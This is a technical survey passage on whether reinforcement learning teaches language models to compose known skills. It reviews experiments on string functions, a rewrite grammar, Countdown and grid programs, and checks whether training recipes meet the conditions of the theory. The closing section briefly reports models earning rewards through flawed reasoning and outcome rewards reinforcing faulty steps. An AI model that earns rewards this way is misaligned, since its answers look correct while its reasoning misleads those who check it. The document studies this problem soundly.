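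Real training can only approximate these updates. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its exact solution, the final shortfall in reward is at most $\beta\log(2C_{\text{base}})/T$ after $T$ rounds, where $C_{\text{base}}$ is the average number of base-model samples needed to see a best response. On most prompts, the model also always remains at least half as likely as the base model to give a best response. For 1,000 rounds, "most" means at least 82% of prompts, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

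In a small simulation with exact gradients, REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps cut this to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 steps cut it to 520. The full guarantees for versions of PPO and similar methods assume a linear model with frozen features. The paper does not test the theory by training a language model.

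Resets don't help the model find solutions that the base model lacks. With exact updates, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $C_{\text{base}}$, so a response that the base model gives once in $10^{12}$ samples would take about $28\beta/\varepsilon$ rounds. But an exact update raises the probability of good responses even if they have never been sampled. When the updates have to be estimated from samples, the bound for the PPO variant grows in proportion to $C_{\text{base}}$, and a response that rare is again impractical to find.

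## Controlled experiments on whether language models learn to compose skills

When a model solves a new kind of problem after reinforcement learning, its pre-training data may have included thousands of similar problems. Several research groups have tried to rule this out by inventing tasks or controlling what the model learned beforehand, so that they can test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills it already has. Experiments on string functions, an artificial grammar and arithmetic puzzles suggest that it can, while one on grid programs suggests that it can't.

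### Following a chain of functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) used 25 functions that transform strings, for example by sorting, reversing or rotating the characters, removing repeated letters, or putting brackets around each character. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, couldn't guess what they did from their names. A level-$n$ problem asks for the result of $n$ nested functions. If func_16 removes adjacent repeats and func_2 reverses the string, then func_2(func_16("aab")) is a level-2 problem whose answer is "ba".

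In the first stage of training, the model saw the definition of one function at a time and worked out its result on various strings. Yuan and colleagues kept about 116,000 correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting prompts and responses, so it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, the model saw only function names. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final strings on compositions of functions from one part of the set, and the tests used compositions of functions from the other part.

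Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. If the steps were independent, 90% accuracy per function would give 81% on pairs. The model could apply each function but mostly failed to use one function's result as the next one's input. In the 20-step example, by contrast, the model only lacked accuracy on the individual steps.

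Training on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on held-out pairs and 27% on chains of three, which the model had never trained on. Training on a mixture of single functions and pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Accuracy fell to about 6% on chains of five and 2% on chains of six, probably in part because some functions lengthen the string, which makes every later step harder.

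Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to classify the responses to three-function problems. Before the second stage, most failures ignored the composition entirely, and most of the rest misread the nesting. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, no response ignored the composition, and the most common failure was a mistake in applying a single function. This change suggests that little of the gain comes from shortcuts that avoid composition, such as skipping the reversal of a string that will then be sorted, which gives the same result.

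Yuan and colleagues also compared the models before and after reinforcement learning with up to 1,024 samples per problem. As the number of samples grew, the trained model's advantage shrank on single functions and pairs but widened on longer chains. For chains of five, it grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. They take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill.

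A gap that widens with more samples can also appear when training only makes rare successes more common. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.1% and another with probability 1%. The gap between them is 0.9 points with one sample, 54 points with 100 samples and 36 points with 1,024. On hard problems, a test may end before the gap starts to narrow. The starting model also already solved about one in 20 attempts at chains of three and one in 100 at chains of four, so repeated sampling could solve many of those problems, which makes the longer chains better evidence.

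As in the 20-step example, querying the model one step at a time might do even better than training. If the model trained on single functions kept its 90% accuracy on the intermediate strings, this method would solve about 73% of chains of three. Reinforcement learning taught the model to carry out this procedure by itself within one response.

### Joining steps into shortcuts

Llama's pre-training data surely contained many nested function calls, so the model may already have had some ability to compose before the experiment. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) raises this objection and avoids it by pre-training a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar.

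The grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three longer strings. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. No two expansions are the same, so each string contracts back to only one letter. The pre-training data are random chains of expansions and contractions that apply one rule at a time.

During reinforcement learning, the model receives a long word and must contract it to the single letter from which Abdulsalam and colleagues generated it. For example, it can contract ndiq to qiq, then to qs, then to a. The reward is 1 if the response has the right format and ends in the right letter. The reward doesn't depend on whether the intermediate steps follow the grammar.

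A response can have at most 256 tokens. Difficulty-1 problems fit within this limit when the model applies one rule at a time, difficulty-2 problems need one step too many, and so on. To solve the harder problems, the model has to combine steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues use the term "macro contraction" for joining two contractions that depend on each other, such as rewriting `nds` directly as `a`. They use "parallel contraction" for carrying out two independent contractions at once, such as rewriting `ndiq` directly as `qs`. Any other rewrite that isn't a rule of the grammar counts as spurious.

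They gave the pre-trained model up to 1,024 attempts at 16 problems of each difficulty.

| Difficulty | Solved within 64 samples | Within 256 | Within 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 3 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On difficulties 4 and 5 together, the pre-trained model failed 32,768 times in a row, so its average success rate is below about one in 11,000 with 95% confidence. After training on difficulties 1 to 3, the model solved problems at these higher difficulties within 16 samples. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to meeting the definition of going beyond the base model, because the whole pre-training distribution is known and the base model had far more attempts than the trained model.

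The length limit explains part of the result. With more tokens, the pre-trained model might solve some of the harder problems one rule at a time. It probably wouldn't solve all of them, since it also failed all 1,024 attempts at six of the 16 difficulty-1 problems, which fit within the limit.

Because the grammar is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every rewrite the model made during training. At first the model mainly got better at using single rules. Macro contractions began to increase after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The number of newly discovered macros peaked at around 10,000 iterations, and by the end of training, most macros in the model's responses had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. The model had built up a stock of reusable shortcuts without being explicitly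 rewarded for using them.

The order of the pre-training data affected whether this happened. When contractions tended to follow one another in the pre-training chains, reinforcement learning later produced many macros. Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained another model on data with nearly the same share of contractions but fewer in a row, and it developed far fewer macros. The model apparently needed practice applying several contractions in succession, in addition to knowing each rule.

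In this grammar, each macro is a fixed string that the model could memorise. To test for more general shortcuts, they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, using unfamiliar tokens for the logic gates. Supervised training taught the model to eliminate one gate at a time. Under a 128-token limit, it then rarely solved circuits that required a shortcut, even with 1,024 samples. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 samples at four increasing levels of difficulty, out of 40 circuits at each level. Every successful response used only valid steps.

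The shortcuts worked with new variable names but transferred only to similar cases. Training required the model to simplify $X\oplus(Y\oplus Y)$ to $X$, where $\oplus$ means exclusive or. The model also simplified $X\lor(Y\oplus Y)$ to $X$ on seven of nine circuits, although training had never required that shortcut. Both shortcuts remove a part that always equals zero. Simplifying $(X\land Y)\lor X$ to $X$ requires a different idea, and the model did not do it in any of 11 opportunities.

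### Why rejection fine-tuning falls behind

In both studies, reinforcement learning worked better than rejection fine-tuning. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on pairs of functions with rejection fine-tuning, its accuracy reached only 15% on held-out pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three functions.

Since rejection fine-tuning becomes REINFORCE when it resamples after every small update, the gap must come from how the two methods were run. Yuan and colleagues collected a new dataset for each of about six rounds of rejection fine-tuning, while their reinforcement learning resampled at every step. A lack of data probably didn't cause the gap. If each round followed the recipe of the first stage, it drew 500,000 responses, while 600 steps of reinforcement learning trained on about 154,000. But the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning did better because it resampled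 more often or because it penalised wrong answers.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared rejection fine-tuning and GRPO under more closely matched conditions, with the same prompt distribution, the same optimiser and four fresh samples per prompt. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. Rejection fine-tuning also led to many attempted shortcuts, but most were invalid.

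They explain this by looking at how GRPO treats any feature of a response, such as a particular rewrite. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group succeed, and that the feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO pushes the feature up or down in proportion to

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

If two of four responses succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the expression equals −1, so GRPO discourages the rewrite. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on both successful responses, including the one with the invalid rewrite. The failures matter because groups are small and the model repeatedly trains on whichever responses happened to succeed.

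GRPO also weights successes differently from rejection fine-tuning. In a group of four, a lone success gets an advantage of 1.73, three successes get 0.58 each, and four get zero. Rejection fine-tuning weights every success equally, so as the model improves, more of the training goes to problems it already solves. This could cause a plateau even if penalties for wrong answers made no difference, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

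### Separating composition from length

A chain of four functions is both longer than a pair and a new combination. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue that earlier work, including Yuan and colleagues', tends to confuse handling longer problems with handling new combinations. The held-out pairs in the string experiment partly answer this objection, because they are no longer than the training problems. Park and colleagues separate length from novelty using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

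A Countdown solution can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. Replacing the numbers with letters gives a pattern. For example, $8+2\times9\div3$ has the pattern $A\times B\div C+D$, where the part of the sum with more numbers is written first. After merging expressions that differ only in the order of terms or in unnecessary brackets, there are 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six. An experiment can test length by using puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and composition by using patterns missing from training without adding numbers.

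Ordinary Countdown data would make this hard to measure. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from a common dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns for three and four numbers never appeared, mostly because random multiplications and divisions rarely give a whole number below 100. Park and colleagues therefore chose each pattern first, then looked for numbers that fit it. They used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen2.5 on puzzles with three and four numbers. The table shows the share of puzzles that the smallest and largest models solved within 32 samples.

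| Numbers | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 93% | 36% | 98% |
| 5 (not in training) | 2% | 68% | 8% | 75% |
| 6 (not in training) | 1% | 41% | 2% | 45% |

The small model's result on four numbers resembles the relay in the theory of composing known operations. At first the model had almost no chance of solving these puzzles, but training also included three-number puzzles, which it already solved in about 2% of attempts. The results on five and six numbers show that the skill extends to longer puzzles, but they are weaker evidence of what repeated sampling could achieve, because 32 samples is a small number and a program could try every distinct five-number expression in about 67,000 attempts.

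To test composition separately, Park and colleagues removed $A/B+C$ from the training data, along with every four-number pattern built from it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to produce these patterns anyway, starting with the three-number one. The base model could write such expressions but rarely did so for the right puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget. Training may still have rewarded the removed patterns, because the reward accepts any correct expression and a puzzle built from another pattern may also have had a solution that used a removed one.

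The model learned some tree shapes more easily than others. A balanced tree splits the four numbers into two pairs. A left-heavy tree, such as $(A-B/C)/D$, has three of the numbers before the main operator, and a right-heavy tree, such as $A/(B-C/D)$, has three after it. The table shows how often the model's final answers of each shape were correct.

| Main operation | Shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
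| Division | Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division | Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction | Balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction | Left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | Right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |

Balanced trees were the most reliable throughout, and the same ordering of shapes appeared on five-number puzzles. Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty of right-heavy trees to a "lookahead bottleneck", because the model has to commit to dividing $A$ before it has worked out the divisor. Supervised training led to a different order of learning, so they think the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning and not from the puzzles. The evidence for their claim that the bottleneck is fundamental is weak, because right-heavy trees were much harder only for the smallest model, and the largest handled right-heavy subtraction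 slightly better than left-heavy.

Yuan and colleagues also used Countdown to test whether composition learned on one task helps with another. They first taught a model both the string functions and two-number Countdown puzzles, then ran reinforcement learning only on the string functions. Training on single functions and pairs raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, compared with 20% after training on single functions alone. On four-number puzzles, accuracy rose from near zero to about 6%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown training failed completely. The transfer is surprising because following a list of functions involves no search, but it is much weaker than the effect of training directly on Countdown.

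### A task where reinforcement learning adds no depth

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its models see examples of input grids and their output grids, and must write a program that turns each input into its output. The programs combine 119 basic operations, such as mirroring or recolouring a grid, and a program's depth is the number of operations it chains together. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 sampled programs gives the right output on every held-out example, and the base models solved none.

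Ma and Anand took unusual care to ensure that their problems required composition. They filtered out programs they call reducible, which a shallower program can replace. For example, mirroring a grid horizontally and then vertically takes two operations, but rotating it by 180 degrees gives the same result in one. Even an irreducible program can give the same results as a shallower one on the examples shown. If a program mirrors and recolours a grid, and the example grids are symmetric, recolouring alone fits them. Ma and Anand therefore chose examples that rule out every shallower program.

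Supervised fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B depth-2 programs only when the training data met both conditions.

| Training programs | Examples that rule out shallower programs | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The model solved a steadily larger share of depth-2 problems as the data included more irreducible programs, reaching 33.6% with 250. Its successes covered 139 different pairs of operations, so it hadn't just memorised combinations. Replacing irreducible programs with reducible ones reduced the gain. With 100 programs in the data, the share of problems solved fell from 14.7% when 16% of the programs were reducible to 3.6% when 77% were.

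Reinforcement learning added very little. GRPO never produced a working depth-2 program when it started from a model fine-tuned only on single operations. When it started from a model that had learned some depth-2 programs, it raised the share of depth-2 problems solved within 64 samples by 2.1 points, but the gain disappeared with 256 samples or more. Performance at depths 3 and 4 stayed flat under both GRPO and PPO. Adding 500 depth-3 programs to the supervised data raised depth-3 performance from 1.0% to 10.6%, but depth-4 performance only from 1.4% to 2.4%. Ma and Anand conclude that the supervised data determines the depth a model can reach, and that reinforcement learning doesn't extend it.

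This evidence is serious because the experiments tested 500 problems at each depth, used several random seeds, reproduced the finding about supervised data with three sizes of Qwen3 and with Llama-3.1-8B, and removed shortcuts that other studies may have missed. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also finds that supervised data affect later generalisation. Training on solutions with two or three steps led to better results on unfamiliar problems than training on single steps. Leaving some basic skills out of the supervised data hurt those results, especially after reinforcement learning.

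### What could explain the disagreement

The four tasks differ in several ways at once.

| | String functions | Rewrite grammar | Countdown | Grid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Function names in order | A word | Numbers and a target | Example grids |
| What it must find | The result | A way to reduce the word | An expression | A program |
| Success before RL | About 5% on chains of three | Half of difficulty-1 problems within 64 samples | 2–10% on three numbers | 0 or about 20% of depth-2 problems within 64 samples, depending on supervised data |
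| Problems used for RL | One and two functions | Difficulties 1–3 | Three and four numbers | Depths unspecified |
| Harder problems that improved | Three or more functions | Difficulties 4 and 5 | Five and six numbers | None |

The failure of GRPO after training on single operations is consistent with the other results. Yuan and colleagues also found that rewarding a model on single functions doesn't teach it to compose them. To learn composition through reinforcement learning, a model needs to succeed occasionally on problems that require at least one combination. Models did so on pairs of string functions and on three-number Countdown puzzles, which combine two operations. The model in the grid experiment never solved a depth-2 program, so GRPO had no successes to reinforce.

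Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, use the same kind of string task to show how much the starting success rate matters. A small transformer trained on one- and two-operation problems never found a correct answer to a five-operation problem during GRPO, even with twice the usual sampling budget, so it learned nothing. They then had the model apply the operations one at a time and briefly fine-tuned it on the resulting solutions, 77% of which were fully correct. After this warm-up, GRPO improved the model steadily. An experiment with the same task and algorithm can therefore seem to show that reinforcement learning teaches composition or that it doesn't, depending on how the model was trained beforehand.

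Starting success rates don't explain the other result, in which Ma and Anand's model could already write some depth-2 programs. One possible reason is that the model has to find these programs, while it only has to carry out the string functions. The abstract of *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* contrasts its findings with earlier ones on "simpler nested function execution". With 119 operations there are up to 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million triples, although many don't fit together. Every problem in the string task can be solved by applying the innermost function first, then using its result. There may be no equally general rule for finding a grid program.

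But the size of the search can't be the whole explanation, because Countdown also requires search, with about 2.5 million distinct expressions for six numbers, and reinforcement learning did help on longer Countdown problems. One difference may be that a model can easily check a Countdown guess by doing the arithmetic in its chain of thought, then try another. Running a program on a grid this way takes much more work. If so, the model may have transferred a better habit of guessing and checking to longer Countdown puzzles, and that habit would help less on grids.

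The basic skills may also have been weaker in Ma and Anand's experiments. Yuan and colleagues used about 4,600 training examples per string function, while Ma and Anand describe using between 550 and 1,000 single-operation programs, or about five to eight per operation. Reinforcement learning on combinations can't make up for operations the model doesn't know well unless the model succeeds often enough to improve at them during training.

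The depth of the reinforcement learning problems could matter too. In the other studies, training included problems just hard enough to require new combinations. Ma and Anand's poster doesn't give the depths of their training problems, and they have yet to release the full paper and code. If training included no depth-3 problems, or the model almost never solved them, GRPO could improve at depth 3 only through transfer from depth 2, where it had gained just 2.1 points.

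None of this explains why the gain at depth 2 was so small. A few hundred supervised programs improved performance across many pairs of operations, so a correct program for one pair evidently helps with others. The model was already finding some correct depth-2 programs, and training on those should have helped in the same way. Perhaps the programs it found mostly used pairs it already handled well, while the supervised programs introduced pairs it would never have tried. An experiment could test this by using the same functions in two tasks, one where the model applies a given chain and one where it works out the chain from examples.

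## Do current training recipes meet the conditions of the proofs?

Each theorem in which training succeeds assumes something about the base model, the training problems or the reward. The table gives the main conditions.

| Result | Proved by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering makes long solutions common | Tsilivis and colleagues | Complete solutions in the pre-training data, not too rare |
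| Short problems make long ones learnable | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Atomic skills present; no large gaps in difficulty; one procedure for all lengths; wrong routes rarely rewarded |
| Few updates find the correct chain | Barzilai and colleagues | Each correct step makes success likelier; successes keep coming |
| Ordered stages reduce the cost | Bu and colleagues | Hints or checks on partial results; one path for every input |
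| Self-training extends the length | Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025 | Atomic skills present; one procedure for all lengths; correct self-made labels |
| Selecting failed problems saves samples | Rajaraman and colleagues, first paper | Base model sometimes solves every problem in full |
| Short blocks extend to long problems | Rajaraman and colleagues, second paper | Checkable sub-problems; one rule for every step |
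| Process rewards avoid exponential search | Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | A reliable check of every step |
| Exploring token by token finds rare responses | Foster and colleagues | Features that show which next tokens are good |
| Resets preserve rare solutions | Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Exploration kept up by renewing the reference model |

Readers can check several of these conditions for mathematics and code using technical reports on open models. Less is public about long agent tasks, in which a model runs commands or searches the web over many turns before a checker scores the result.

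### Atomic skills

Outsiders don't know exactly what data a commercial base model was pre-trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems. These are worded as stories about a zoo or a school, and they get harder as the number of arithmetic operations increases. Pre-training used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

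They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pre-training range, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The gains reached 42%, but disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or far too hard. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, no training range improved pass@128, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts.

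A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data came from a new story setting. Pre-training covered problems of up to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the new one. Reinforcement learning then used both settings at every difficulty. It failed in the new setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. If the share is measured in tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens, which is likely far more than a real corpus contains for its rarest skills.

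Knowing each skill separately may not be enough. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string and to add three to its first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but they solved none of 150 problems that chained two to four operations, even with 64 attempts at each. After GRPO, two of the models still had zero accuracy, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average of 48%.

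A possible explanation is that Gemma earned occasional rewards in training despite scoring zero on the test. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. At that rate, a test of 150 problems would include no solved problem almost two thirds of the time. Supervised training on just 100 worked compositions also gave Qwen3-1.7B, one of the failing models, enough correct answers for GRPO to reinforce. Its accuracy was 6% after the supervised training and 45% after GRPO. "Atomic skills present" therefore has to include some ability to chain the skills, which the model in the relay theorem already has on its shortest problems.

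Testing skills in isolation can also make a model seem less able to learn from reinforcement learning than it is. Qu trained other models first on the rotation alone, then on 300 worked compositions of both operations. These models failed nearly every isolated test of the addition, yet GRPO raised their accuracy on compositions from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing isolated skills predicts anything beyond what sampling full solutions predicts.

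Developers can supply missing skills by mid-training, which continues next-token training on data close to the later reinforcement learning tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that, with total compute held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. In mathematics and code, models clearly have many of the basic skills but may lack the rarer ones, so the skills condition is partly met. It is not known whether the condition is met for long agent tasks.

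### No large gaps in difficulty

Open training recipes control difficulty by selecting problems based on how often the model solves them. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers kept only problems that the starting model solved 20–80% of the time. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's rewards barely rose on an unfiltered mathematics dataset, but rose significantly after the developers kept only problems that the model solved in one to four of eight attempts.

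The usual explanation is that a model learns most from a group of attempts when some succeed and some fail. In a group of $G$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the expected number of pairs of one success and one failure is $G(G-1)p(1-p)$. With 16 attempts, this number is 60 at $p=0.5$ and 2.4 at $p=0.01$. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) therefore aims for a success rate of 50% by restarting attempts from saved parts of earlier ones.

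A strict lower limit on success rate removes many of the problems on which a model could go beyond its base. *LiteResearcher* (2026) trains web research agents only on questions they answer correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. An agent with a 2% chance of answering a question correctly fails all eight attempts 85% of the time, so this filter usually discards the question. For the relay in the theory to work, such questions must return to the training set once easier ones have improved the model.

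Some recipes do bring them back. *LiteResearcher* remeasures difficulty before each stage of training, and *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) filters its remaining data with intermediate checkpoints. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) drops problems that the starting model always solves, then gradually shifts its sampling towards problems with lower success rates. Its developers found that this kept learning stable across several subjects, unlike random sampling. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) filters both before and during training, and found that the second filter still helped substantially.

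*Olmo 3* (2025) filters each batch much as DAPO does and refills it with other problems, so hard problems stay in the pool for later.

These measurements are expensive for agent tasks. To avoid running full web searches, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning* had a strong language model answer each web question 32 times from memory and kept the questions the model got right less than 30% of the time. This removes questions that don't require a search, but it doesn't show whether the agent being trained can answer the rest.

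Success rate is also only a proxy for difficulty in the relay theorem, where difficulty depends only on length. In a real dataset, a geometry problem and a number theory problem may both have a 20% success rate without either one preparing the model for harder problems of the other kind. A dataset can therefore include problems at every success rate and still have large gaps in difficulty within each subject. Open recipes for mathematics and code partly meet this condition. Agent recipes use similar filters, but it is not known whether their tasks form a gradual enough progression.

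### One procedure for easy and hard problems

The relay works because practice on short problems improves the same skill that long ones need. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether easy mathematics problems help with hard ones. (A different Qu wrote *Primitives and Paths*.) They collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, and trained the model on these alone or mixed with easy ones. They also tried giving the model the start of a human-written solution to each hard problem during part of the training. All results in the table are from tests on the hard problems without hints.

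| Training problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@1 after training with hints | Pass@16 after training with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Without hints, adding easy problems made the model worse at the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already gets rewards, at the expense of problems where it gets none. Dilution may also have contributed, since only about a fifth of the problems in the largest mixture were hard. But the runs with hints also included many easy problems and did far better.

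They then trained on just one easy problem and one hard one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard problem, while a related one was less harmful. The paper is inconsistent about whether the related problem helped. According to the main text, progress was slightly faster than when training on the hard problem alone, but according to a figure caption, it took many more training steps.

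This is consistent with the relay theorem, in which all problems depend on a single number. A language model has billions of parameters, and changes that improve it on one kind of problem can make it less likely to solve another. Problems within a family such as multiplication can reasonably be described as sharing one procedure, and the experiments covered earlier found transfer to longer problems. The broad mixtures that developers use for mathematics and code meet this condition only partly at best. Whether agent tasks meet it is not known, but the variety of tools and environments makes a single shared procedure seem less likely.

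### Hints and partial solutions

A hint moves the model past the part of a problem where it usually fails. In POPE, the hint is the shortest tested opening of a human solution from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, POPE uses a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts for hard problems include the hint. The model never trains on the human text itself.

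Qu and colleagues found that the improvement on problems with hints carries over to problems without them partly because reasoning models go back over earlier steps. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to any of the partial solution, it solved more problems with hints but did worse without them. Repeating the early steps presumably takes the model through points it might also reach without help.

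Supervised training on the complete human solutions did much worse than POPE, with only 2.0% pass@1 on the hard problems. The POPE paper suggests that imitating a very different style of reasoning disrupted the model's own reasoning.

The gains on other tests varied. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, hints raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 only from 61.9% to 62.0%. On HMMT 2025, usually a harder competition, they raised pass@1 from 37.0% to 40.5% and pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%.

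The base model also had some success on the "hard" problems when Qu and colleagues retested it. Its average pass@1 was 0.57%, or about one correct answer in 175 attempts. At that rate, the model has a 48% chance of failing all 128 attempts used in the original selection. POPE makes these problems much easier to learn, but the results don't show that it works on problems that the base model solves about once in a million attempts.

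In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce PrefixRL, which uses partial solutions that the base model wrote. For each of 1,000 hard problems, they sampled until they found one correct solution. They cut it at three random points between 40% and 80% of the way through, and trained the model both to continue from each cut and to solve the whole problem.

The strongest alternative to PrefixRL was supervised training on the same solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute, including the compute spent on the initial search. By the end, its solve rate on the training problems was 45 percentage points higher with a Llama model and 30 points higher with a Qwen model, in both cases without partial solutions in the prompt. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

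The Llama model failed all 512 attempts at these problems in an initial test, but further sampling found a correct solution to every one. When the solutions come from the base model, therefore, the only outside information comes from the checker, and repeated sampling has already solved the training problems. PrefixRL makes better use of those rare successes. It also worked when Llama was trained with partial solutions from a Qwen model, which can contain ideas that Llama would rarely have produced.

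Training only on problems with partial solutions still improved performance on the original problems, though it took longer when the partial solutions covered most of the work. On one problem, over half of the prompts mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, but training made the model use it less and favour an approach that had appeared in under 2% of its responses at the start, so the model wasn't just copying the approach it was shown.

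Setlur and colleagues also prove a separation. For some reward and base model, the expected reward after PrefixRL exceeds that after standard reinforcement learning by at least

$$1-TN\,e^{-H},$$

where $T$ is the number of updates, $N$ the number of samples per update and $H$ the length of a response. With $H=30$ and a billion samples in total, the gap is at least 0.9999. PrefixRL learns the last steps first and works backwards, like the hint-decreasing schedule in the theory of ordered stages.

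However, this comparison leaves out the attempts needed to find the correct solutions to cut up. If the base model succeeds only once in $e^H$ attempts, finding one takes about $10^{13}$ attempts for $H=30$. The exponential advantage requires solutions that someone else supplied or that earlier computation already found. The proof also assumes that some model in the class can reproduce the supplied solutions exactly.

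Most mathematics training problems come with a human-written solution, according to Qu and colleagues, so hints are often available. But the decomposition theorem needs checkable sub-problems, and a hint may not correspond to one, so mathematics only partly meets the condition. In code, tests of individual functions can make sub-problems checkable when such tests exist. Restarting an agent task halfway is harder, because the files, running programs and web pages must be restored along with the text. It is not known how widely developers of frontier models use such methods.

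### Keeping up exploration

GRPO limits how much a single update can raise the probability of a token. Many open recipes, including *Olmo 3*, use "clip-higher", a looser limit on increases that lets rare successful choices gain probability faster. Another common approach is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more tokens.

Qu and colleagues tested both on their hard problems. Neither made more problems solvable than ordinary training did, and both could make the model's choices increasingly random. They explain that a single update towards a rare correct response lowers the model's confidence in its usual tokens without teaching it the whole response, and that randomness can build up over repeated updates.

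They also tried optimizing pass@k directly, which likewise failed to make more hard problems solvable. For a problem with success probability $p$, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The multiplier makes no difference when every sampled response is wrong. (Optimizing pass@k can still help preserve variety on problems the model sometimes solves.)

The theory's remedy for coverage collapse, repeatedly renewing the reference model in a KL penalty, also differs from common practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many reasoning recipes have removed the penalty. Those recipes have no reference model to renew, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them. Recipes for mathematics and code partly meet the exploration condition because they try to preserve randomness, but randomness alone isn't the exploration that the proofs assume. It's not known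 whether recipes for agents meet the condition.

### Rewards for wrong reasoning

*DRIFT* (2026) reports that models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions through flawed reasoning. With four options, a random guess earns a reward a quarter of the time. Open-ended questions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether checking the reasoning helps on their artificial word problems. They replaced 80% of the outcome reward with a score for correct intermediate steps. This raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced structural errors in the solutions. Rewarding the model only when every step was correct also helped. Outcome rewards had apparently reinforced some faulty reasoning, even though the checker judged the final answers correctly.

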